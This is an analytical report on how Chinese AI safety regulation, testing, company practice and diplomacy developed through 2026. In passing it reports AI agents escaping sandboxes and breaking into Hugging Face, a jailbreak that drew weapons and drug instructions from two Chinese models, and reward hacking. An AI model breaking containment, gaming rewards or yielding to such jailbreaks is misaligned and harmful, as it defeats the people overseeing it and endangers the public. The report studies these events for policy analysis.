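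Like the generative AI rules, the standard as reported applies only to products offered to the public, so it doesn't cover the case Wang described. A model that breaks out of a sandbox is usually still in testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were still being tested. For public products, the standard could make a company prove that its agent stops on command before selling it, which would be a real gain.

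### Incidents or speeches?

The table measures each step from the first official warning about OpenClaw.

| Date | Step | Weeks since first warning | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Industry ministry alert | 0 | Warning |
| Mid-March | CNCERT warning | 5 | Warning |
| About a week later | State security manual | 6 | Warning |
| 8 May | Policy of three agencies | 13 | Guides officials |
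| 27 June | Order for a mandatory standard | 20 | Starts the drafting |
| Mid-July | CAC's global initiative | 23 | None |
| 1 September | Wang Lihong's remarks | 30 | None |
| Late December 2027 | Deadline for the standard | 99 | Binding once in force |

Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July came ten weeks after the policy and nearly three weeks after the order, so it cannot have caused either. Li Qiang warned of losing control of technology in Dalian only three days before the order, too late to have started a project that first had to go through proposal and review. Xi's January remark on future technologies came early enough to have had an influence, but the CAC official who explained the background to the May policy cited Xi's address to the April 2025 study session. That address gave regulators a general instruction more than a year earlier, so it doesn't explain why they acted on agents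 in the spring of 2026.

The regulators' language was also ahead of their leaders'. The CAC referred to agents' "behavioural loss of control" in May, before either Li or Xi is known to have publicly linked the term to AI. Official concern about agents therefore predates Xi's speech.

OpenClaw explains the timing better. A commentary published by Huanqiu attributes the timing of the May policy to the wide use of OpenClaw and similar agents in 2026, which had shown that people could induce an agent to launch cyberattacks. CNCERT issued the warning and then went on to draft the standard, which is further evidence of a direct connection. Wang's remarks also have more in common with recent incidents than with any leader's speech. They came less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and in August, according to Reuters, researchers had reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3,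 got past a British test sandbox.

The incidents were only part of the reason for the policy. When explaining its background, the CAC official mentioned phone assistants and other agents already in wide use, but not OpenClaw. The government had wanted agents in most of the economy since August 2025 and would have needed rules for them at some point. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds an industrial motive. Just over two weeks before the policy, a security review had blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a sign that Beijing regards agents as a strategic industry.

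The push for adoption has since become stronger. China's digital development plan for 2026 to 2030 raises the target for intelligent devices and agents from 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 90 per cent by 2030, and includes plans for specific rules for agents, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. This helps explain why regulators have concentrated on leaks and permissions, the problems most likely to put ordinary users and companies off agents in the next few years. Agents escaping their operators' control have so far mostly been a problem for laboratories.

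## Model testing and company practice: has behaviour followed the words?

Most Chinese rules on AI take effect when a product reaches the public, so developers largely decide what happens in the laboratory before then. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview on this subject with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Evidence of a change inside companies therefore has to come from voluntary tests and what developers choose to publish.

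### CAICT's safety benchmark

In April 2024, CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, launched its AI safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It runs the tests with the AI Industry Alliance, which persuades companies to take part. The benchmark has always covered more subjects than the published results do.

| Period | Subjects in the benchmark | Published results |
|---|---|---|
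| 2024 | Forbidden content, resistance to attacks, safety of applications; also a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity | Safeguards against attacks such as hidden instructions |
| 2025 | As in 2024 | Invented facts; security of coding models |
| From February 2026 | Adds frontier safety, safety in fields such as energy and finance, and agents | First quarter: agents that run on users' devices |

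The frontier part of the 2026 version covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China calls the update CAICT's most comprehensive so far. The 2024 version had already touched on runaway AI, with items on power and hostility to humanity, but CAICT published no results on such subjects in 2025.

In the first results under the new version, agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, which shows why agents need separate tests. Chinese developers have years of experience filtering the text that models produce, but much less experience restricting the actions models take.

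For the first half of 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests of coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, among other things. These tests cover only part of the new benchmark, and CAICT has set no clear date for testing the rest. It planned to issue certificates and publish results after assessments in June and July. But the tests are voluntary, and ChinAI notes that CAICT has anonymised most of its past results, so a developer risks little by scoring badly.

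### Attack code and the low ranking of loss of control

CAICT's most detailed work on a frontier risk concerns cyberattacks. In July 2025 it rated 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It put two at high risk, nine at medium, three at low and one in its safest class, "controllable".

The testers asked models to write code from a description, to rewrite existing code and to explain code. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts to generate it from a description, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted 53.7 per cent of malicious requests to rewrite code. CAICT tested no foreign models in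 this round, so the figures don't show whether Chinese models were worse than others.

CAICT published the full results in November 2025, alongside the report that gave loss of control over AGI a medium-low priority, mainly because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The report's category for frontier risks has two parts, "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. Its example of self-awareness is AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. That is a weak example, because ordinary programs constantly exchange data in forms that people can't read.

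CAICT also compared Chinese benchmarks with foreign ones and found that foreign testers put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese testers on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A test that CAICT ran with the financial technology company Ant Group is an example of the Chinese emphasis. They examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. Safety researchers often read such text for signs of deception, but CAICT and Ant Group checked it for sensitive material, found some in 6 per cent of cases, and called this a new kind of content security risk.

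CAICT's testing in 2025 matched its ranking of risks. It measured attack code extensively and published nothing on loss of control. Three months after the report, it added loss of control to the benchmark. This makes future tests possible, but it is not evidence that CAICT now considers the risk more urgent.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, began publishing its own measurements of frontier AI risk in late 2025. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China devoted to catastrophic risks. The platform reports separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Developers use different methods to assess their own models and nobody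 verifies the results, so a common set of measurements makes it easier to compare models and follow them over time.

The indices had already risen sharply in all four areas over the year before the first results. A rise can occur because models become more capable of doing harm or because their safeguards become weaker. Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated, according to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, something content rules already require of Chinese companies. Getting a model to behave well when nobody has asked it for anything dangerous is a different problem, which no Chinese regulator yet requires companies to solve.

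On 19 July Concordia launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference, and in August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version changed the tests or the scoring, some of the increase could come from those changes. The platform covers developers worldwide, so the overall trend does not show how Chinese companies in particular are doing. The platform itself is still good evidence of change within China's safety community, which had no regular public measurements of catastrophic risk before. *People's Daily* and a newspaper run by Xinhua both covered the platform soon after its launch.

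### Testers without the power to demand access

The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has more technical skill in testing than either CAICT or Concordia. Paul Triolo argues this in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of conference observations for the Asia Society, an American institution (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He says that because the laboratory trains large models itself, its staff know how to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The laboratory's OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of tests on open and closed models. Zeng Yi's group in Beijing is working on the more conceptual question of which catastrophic risks a tester should look for.

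With two partners, the laboratory also built PACEbench, which measures how well models can attack computer systems. Older tests often gave a model one isolated flaw to exploit. PACEbench has it search several machines without knowing which are vulnerable, link several attacks and get past real defences. Seven leading models could exploit some simple flaws, but none got past defences such as website firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. Within a year Z.ai was delaying a release because of its model's hacking skills, so reassuring test results in this field can go out of date quickly.

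The laboratory and Concordia AI have also written a framework for managing frontier risks, but neither can impose it on a commercial developer. Triolo sees little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand access to a model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops models and does commercial work, so it would have a conflict of interest when judging a competitor.

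### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance. They included the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the technology giants Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and iFlytek, an older AI company. Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken. The companies promised to:

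- fund dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, including by red-teaming
- strengthen data security
- secure the software and hardware on which AI runs
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

CAICT asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and to share their methods for evaluating risk. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as references. These requests gave the commitments some substance, but there is no penalty for breaking them. Outsiders also learn little from a company's report to CAICT unless the company publishes it.

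The main gap is in thresholds, because the 17 companies could fulfil most of the December promises without deciding which test result would stop a release. A separate set of commitments, launched at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, put more emphasis on defining in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable. Three Chinese firms had signed those commitments by early 2025.

Companies have been uneven in publishing dangerous-capability tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes DeepSeek and Alibaba releasing open-weight models within weeks of a similarly capable rival, without presenting safety evaluations comparable to the rival's. They may have run the tests privately and found nothing alarming, but outsiders could not verify this.

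### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In August 2026 Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights, or trained parameters, because "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during training, according to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model. Z.ai had kept the same underlying model as in GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training, and the new version more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

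The delay is clear evidence that a dangerous capability changed a Chinese company's plans. But two weeks is a short time to find and fix serious problems, and Z.ai then released the weights anyway. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above US$10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This may restrain a large cloud company, but it would not affect a small criminal group that downloads the model.

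Moonshot went further two months later. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed material related to hacking from the training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practises. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It failed about twice as often as that version but still did better than the previous Kimi model. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

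Removing knowledge suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse, because users can strip out the refusals. A skilled attacker could still teach the model the missing material. Moonshot accepted a weaker product in one respect, and no other safety measure described here required a Chinese developer to give up as much.

Moonshot's stated aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other models, so it rises as the best closed models get better at hacking. But the rule does give Moonshot a reason to compare its models with others before publishing them.

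Fear of regulation may have played a part. The government had proposed its export controls eight days before, too late to affect the training of a finished model, but newspapers had reported since July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, so developers had time to prepare.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a much weaker example. In August it reportedly created an "AI data and safety" department at the same level in the company as Douyin, its Chinese video app. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) relies on a Chinese news report, not an announcement by ByteDance. The department grew out of a data team, and the work TechNode lists is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. This work and experience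 are useful for content security and product quality, but don't involve testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Should the strongest models be open?

Z.ai and Moonshot both defend open weights by arguing that they help people who protect computer systems. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that get little attention. Z.ai calls its model an "open shield" and offers to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a case that supports Z.ai's argument. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading American models had made them refuse to help.

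The commercial and political arguments are at least as strong. Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so developers depend increasingly on foreign users, and Graylin and colleagues think commercial incentives do more than political ones to keep models open. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that open releases have spread the use of Chinese technology around the world and may improve foreigners' view of China. It infers that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That seems right, though officials would also have let the releases go ahead if they had no tests for such risks.

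Critics point out that a release is permanent. Z.ai acknowledges that it can't control how people modify GLM-5.3. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, is more worried about biology, warning that models with their safeguards removed can make dangerous biological materials easier to obtain or reconstruct. CAICT points to KawaiiGPT, a tool for criminals that spread through the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and took less than five minutes to install. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* quotes a foreign analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming, so the case is better evidence of how fast misuse can spread than of how much damage it does.

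Much of the disagreement is about how much an open model adds to the tools attackers already have. If they can get similar help elsewhere, keeping a model closed mainly hurts defenders. This argument works best for hacking, since a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. It works less well for biological weapons, because a society can't protect its population against a new pathogen in a few days. Since an open model can be reasonably safe in one field and too dangerous in the other, a single yes or no to open weights is too simple.

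Several proposals, including the Tongji University scholars' tiers described earlier, would avoid a single rule for all open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests the government may adopt "tiered governance" (分级管理) along these lines. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and also contributed to the Asia Society collection, expects officials to explore risk tiers and testing before release, and sees little reason for a blanket ban. The TC260 framework's earlier-discussed warnings about open models would support such a system.

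China's support for open models could still weaken. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He) describes the commitment as real but dependent on conditions that may not last. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) also sees no guarantee that the government will keep supporting open models. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) argued that limits on openness might now be necessary. If the government does impose limits, requiring tests for weapons knowledge would be better evidence that it is concerned about catastrophe than capping foreign access would be.

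### Compliance or concern?

Alvin Graylin, who talked to developers at the Shanghai conference in July, reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, not as a research priority of their own. He found that they gave little attention to biological or chemical misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several developers told him that American chip restrictions made matters worse by leaving them less computing power for tests. They may be right, but they would benefit from an end to the restrictions, and a company with more chips might use them to train a larger model instead of running more tests.

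Triolo attended the same conference and saw a major change in thinking. The accounts are compatible because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing companies. Safety testing has become a serious field in China, but companies do not yet routinely use it to decide what to release.

Graylin's conversations also took place before Z.ai delayed its weights and Moonshot filtered its training data. Those decisions support the claim that companies have changed their behaviour, but only on hacking, where the developers' own tests had produced alarming results and the government was preparing controls. Neither company has cancelled a release because of a safety test. There are a few signs that developers are also working on systems that misbehave by themselves. An October issue of AI Safety in China reports, for example, that DeepSeek has tried to reduce "reward hacking",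 in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. But reward hacking also makes an agent less useful, so DeepSeek would have reason to reduce it even if it had no fear of losing control.

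## How outside observers track the change, and where their methods fail

Most outside observers have less direct evidence than Graylin and Triolo. They work from research papers, official texts and press coverage, and their findings depend heavily on what they choose to collect.

### Counting papers, groups and meetings

Concordia AI has published reports on the state of AI safety in China since October 2023. The first edition covered domestic and international governance, technical research, expert views, companies' own rules and public opinion, according to a summary titled *New Report on the State of AI Safety in China*. The report's main finding on regulation was that China had powerful tools, such as the algorithm registry, that officials could adapt to frontier risks but were not yet using for that purpose.

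The next edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Zhou, Ng and Tse of Concordia, counted papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on large models or on AI for scientific research, and left out military weapons and most of AI security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. By this count, Chinese researchers had produced nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that.

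The researchers found little work on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, partly because their rules exclude studies of smaller models. They note that much interpretability work uses such models. The category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes watermarking and deepfake detection, and one of its examples is a Shanghai AI Laboratory test of whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony. The count is good evidence that more scientists in China were studying the safety of large models, but only some of the papers counted dealt with loss of control or weapons.

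Zhou, Ng and Tse also counted "key" research groups. A group qualified if at least one member was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more of the papers. Eleven groups qualified, two fewer than in 2023. The number fell because Concordia changed its count, not because interest had fallen. It raised the threshold, which removed five groups, merged two others and added four. One of the 11 belongs to Microsoft, and researchers based in the United States wrote some of ByteDance's safety papers, so it is hard to define which research is Chinese. As a rough check on quality, the three looked at awards and citations, and found that eight groups had a senior researcher with a major honour. This measures how well known the researchers already were, and is weak evidence of the quality of their safety papers.

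The same report counted eight unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two focused on frontier safety, and most participants were experts on foreign policy or the military.

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July, with an interactive website. The latest paper count, 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, comes second-hand from the podcast Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which takes it from Concordia's database. The podcast calls this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023, but Concordia's own figure for most of that year was six a month, which makes the rise eightfold to tenfold. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, puts the monthly figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred, so China could be level with them or far behind.

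None of these figures measures the share of China's AI research that concerns safety. AI research of every kind has grown quickly there, so the number of safety papers could multiply while their share stayed the same or fell.

Observers who find hardly any independent AI safety organisations in China may also underestimate how worried Chinese researchers are, because charity law and a shortage of funding keep the number low. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle to safety work in China is money, not a lack of concern. Chinese charities must work under Party leadership, and foreign non-profits need a registered office or an approved local partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the Chinese money goes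 to established causes such as health and education. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year. The same conditions push safety work in China into state institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which alone accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database.

### Following an idea into Party documents

Matt Sheehan's article of August 2024 traces one idea, that people might lose control of AI, from scientists' writings to the Central Committee. Sheehan starts with a 2021 paper on AGI in which Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and others warned that AI able to improve itself could cause an "intelligence explosion", with catastrophic results unless people took countermeasures. Gao had standing with the leadership, having lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Later in 2021 the science ministry's advisers called for AI to stay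 under human control, as did Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. A few weeks after that, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister and former AI researcher, to the Bletchley Park summit. The Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight the following July.

The order of events fits the view that scientists persuaded officials, but Sheehan is careful about most of the steps. He notes that the 2021 norms came from one ministry and that China had other reasons to go to Bletchley, above all a fear of being left out of international rule-making. He was more direct in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview with Colville (2024). Asked what senior leaders understand about AI, he replied that "we don't really know". He infers their understanding partly from the people they listen to, such as Andrew Yao, to whom Xi wrote a personal letter. But Xi was congratulating Yao on 20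 years of work in China, so the letter shows that Yao is respected, but not whether Xi shares his fears.

Even a cautious researcher who starts with an official phrase and looks backwards will nearly always find a scientist who said something similar earlier, and will miss the ideas that officials ignored. For example, in a 2023 paper, Yao, Xue Lan and foreign colleagues asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No Party document that Sheehan cites contains this proposal.

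Official texts can also mislead observers about how officials behave. Sheehan saw that the final rules on generative AI were much softer than the draft, and expected the CAC to interfere less with companies. But at the 2024 World AI Conference, entrepreneurs told him that regulators were still constantly testing their models and changing the definition of unacceptable content daily or weekly.

### Translation with notes

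DigiChina and ChinAI translate Chinese texts into English and comment on them. DigiChina sometimes asks several specialists about the same event, as it did after Xi's Shanghai speech, so readers can see where the specialists' views differ. Jeffrey Ding writes most of ChinAI and links to the originals.

In his notes, Ding questions claims that a plain translation would simply repeat. The 2025 CAICT report describes a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek's model fooled ChatGPT into accepting invented rules, but Ding thinks it was ordinary chess. Because he returns to the same institutions, he also notices when they stop publishing. He once checked three safety benchmarks run by Chinese organisations and found that only CAICT's was still updated regularly.

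The selection is less systematic, because readers vote on what Ding translates next. They chose the CAICT report over an article called "The People who Resist AI", and they also picked CAICT's call for companies to join its 2026 tests. As a result, the archive has many policy papers that interest English-speaking specialists but is a poor sample of what people in China write about AI.

### What Chinese readers see of Western warnings

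*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is based on 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays that predict AI far beyond human ability within a few years. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected the sources.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles found |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner | An American state project to stay ahead | 13 |
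| "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks and others | States deterring each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei | The dangers of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The fellow estimates that coverage of each of the last two essays probably reached more than a million readers. Some of the best summaries came from WeChat technology accounts with millions of followers.

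Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned US-China competition, although it is central to all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's text but dropped the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The fellow thinks writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves, because the originals are freely available in China.

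These cuts matter to anyone looking for common ground, because Chinese readers who take Amodei's warning seriously may be responding to a version that leaves out his argument that their own government is part of the danger.

The fellow describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, but the main figure doesn't support "sympathetic", because 85 per cent of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position. A journalist can summarise a frightening essay because it is popular, without believing it. The study also began with essays about danger, so it cannot show how much attention these get compared with product launches or predictions of growth. It did not trace any reader into government either. For that step, the fellow relies on Sheehan's earlier research into how academics and journalists carry foreign debates into Chinese regulation.

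### What the public thinks

Evidence on public opinion is thinner. The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, ran a poll in early March 2024 in which 63 per cent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. Zhou, Ng and Tse, who report the result, caution that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, so they did not represent the population. They also note that The Paper did not explain "loss of control" or ask people to weigh the dangers of AI against its benefits. They do not give the number of respondents or the full wording of the question.

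It is also easy to agree that something "might" happen. Someone who thinks runaway AI is a remote possibility, someone who expects it within ten years, and someone worried about deepfakes could all say yes.

Taking earlier polls into account, the three researchers concluded that people in China seemed to see more benefit than risk in AI. Respondents also seemed to believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction but that people could control the danger. None of the polls had a fully representative sample, and those that asked about extreme risks were the least representative. The polls are too weak to show whether the public pushed officials towards action or followed them.

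### Does Chinese "safety" mean the same thing?

Sheehan told Colville that China and the West had long meant different things by "safety". By 2024 he saw an "emerging area" in which their scientists might mean the same thing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, went further, writing that China cares about the same safety risks "as us".

In the summer of 2025, the China Media Project published a reply that named both men and Scott Singer. It argued that they were reading agreement into the ambiguous word "safety". Its main evidence was the generative AI standard, which lists political offences first among its 31 risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the standard. The project took this as a sign that the companies meant much the same thing by "safety" in both documents. It also asked three Chinese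 chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models praised government policy and named no programmes. The response from Alibaba's model named some but stressed national unity.

The clause from the Third Plenum, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, shows how much of this disagreement depends on translation. It can become either of these:

- "Establish an AI **safety** supervision and regulation system"
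- "Establish an AI **security** supervision and regulation system"

The surrounding text allows the Chinese word to mean either "safety" or "security". English versions of the same passage use "safety" for food and drugs, "cybersecurity" for networks, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology, where the Chinese uses the same word each time.

Both arguments hold under either translation. Sheehan's rests on the clause's position in the document. The China Media Project's rests on what regulators do under the heading of *anquan*, because readers wouldn't learn about political control from either English word. Sheehan better explains what the Central Committee probably had in mind in this clause, but the China Media Project gives the better account of what companies had to do to launch a chatbot.

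The project goes too far when it uses the standard to interpret the companies' commitments. A word that includes censorship can also include other things, and the commitments cover research on the safety of agents and robots, which has little to do with Uyghur culture or Taiwan. The chatbot answers are evidence of censorship, which Sheehan had not denied. But Clark's version is hard to defend, since no American regulator makes a chatbot's answers about human rights part of a safety test.

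In December 2025 the China Media Project tried a better test, which examined results instead of words. Its *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how researchers used a simple, three-year-old trick to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. Both models gave instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax. OpenAI had closed the same loophole, and shut the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. This is strong evidence that close regulation had not made the two Chinese models safe against misuse. It is weaker evidence of what officials believe, because a government can worry about a danger and still fail to prevent it.

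People on the other side have also published awkward findings. Singer and two colleagues reported in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy worldwide. DeepSeek was also absent when companies renewed their domestic commitments in July 2025.

Kendra Schaefer offers a third view in Trivium China's autumn 2026 podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, two governments could agree on a list of dangers and still disagree about who should slow down.

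### Errors that recur

Observers often read a familiar term in a Chinese text as if it had its English meaning. After Xi's Shanghai speech, newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had endorsed open-source AI models. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Alex Colville points out that Xi used a fixed slogan, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which first appeared in the 2017 AI plan and seems to mean sharing in a broader sense. If he is right, Xi promised less about models than the headlines suggested. Two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that its next model would be open, which fits the newspapers' reading, though the company may have decided this earlier. A count of every use of "open source" would miss this ambiguity, and a count of 失控 ("loss of control") would have the same flaw if it didn't separate references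 to machines, file permissions and exports.

Summaries of speeches can mix the speaker's words with the summarizer's. According to Concordia's 2024 report, Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos that January about "red lines" that AI must not cross in order to avoid existential risks, but only "red lines" is in quotation marks. If Li himself said "existential risks", he was far ahead of China's other leaders, but the phrase may be Concordia's explanation of a much more ordinary remark. Only a transcript can settle this, and someone who cites the summary may attribute Concordia's words to Li.

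Advisers are easy to mistake for officials, especially when their titles are impressive. The same 2024 report mentions a statement that loss of control of AI could threaten humanity's existence. It came from an engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, so it could be mistaken for a military position. Most of the article it appeared in was about political security, military security, cyberattacks and the economy. Scholars' drafts of a national AI law caused similar confusion. Concordia labelled the drafts unofficial but called the law "forthcoming", and officials from the legislature, the CAC and two ministries had attended a discussion of one draft. More than two years later there was still no law. The title of Singer and colleagues' paper on CnAISDA avoids this confusion by describing how China's top AI thinkers build "their own" institute.

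The most serious error is to study only texts that mention risk. Anyone who collects speeches, papers and policies about AI safety will find more of them over time, because the government is producing more documents about AI of every kind. Observers can avoid this error by choosing a set of documents for another reason and counting how many mention the danger. Concordia did this on a small scale in 2024. It checked the premier's annual report to the legislature, which promoted the use of AI across the economy but did not mention AGI or large models. It also read accounts of visits that Li and the head of the state planning agency made to AI laboratories, and found one brief reference to safety, on a slide that BAAI had prepared.

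The research firm SemiAnalysis used the same approach on companies in 2026. It began with all 857 models released by nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Starting from a list of Chinese safety reports would have made publishing such results look much more common. But SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, so its result does not show that Chinese developers are worse than American ones.

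### Who the observers are

Concordia AI is both an observer and a participant, since it advises on policy in China and organises forums. It discloses in the 2024 report that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but says that this work was unconnected to the report and that it receives no government funding. A less obvious conflict, found in the list of its activities, is that it served as deputy chief expert of the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee, which the report describes as the alliance's most active body on frontier safety. Concordia has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is growing and that foreigners should engage with that work. Its newsletter does publish evidence against that view, such as the report in *AI Safety in China #24* that CAICT ranked loss of control low.

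The researchers who see growing overlap know each other well. Oliver Guest proposed and supervised the AI Frontiers study of Chinese readers. He also wrote about CnAISDA with Singer, who works with Sheehan at Carnegie. According to the China Media Project, Sheehan and Singer have written a paper on international AI safety with two scientists who contributed to the generative AI standard. These contacts give the researchers information that outsiders lack, but several articles that reach the same conclusion may rest on the same conversations.

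The criticism comes from an even smaller group. Colville interviewed Sheehan for the China Media Project in 2024, wrote its reply to him a year later, and now covers the subject for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The same objection published by both organizations is therefore one analyst's view.

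## Diplomacy and the competing explanations for the shift

Observers disagree about what Chinese officials mean by "safety", but they can check what China has agreed with other governments. The table lists the main steps, none of which places a duty on a Chinese developer.

| Date | Step | What China undertook on safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Principles: human control, testing by level of risk, no misuse by terrorists |
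| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | To identify the risks of the most capable models with other governments and make policies to match |
| May 2024 | First China-US government dialogue on AI, Geneva | To exchange views |
| Later in 2024 | Understanding with the United States on nuclear weapons | To keep the decision to use them under human control |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Proposals for shared tests, threat information and emergency response |
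| May 2026 | Beijing summit | To open a new government dialogue on AI |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | "Coordinated governance", without details |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | To set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks in November |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Human involvement in major military action, by the American account |

### From Bletchley to the Shanghai organisation

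The Bletchley Declaration warns more directly than the other texts that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China agreed to this wording within weeks of publishing its own, more general initiative. But Britain hosted the summit and the text was a compromise among many governments, so China may have agreed to stronger wording than it would have proposed.

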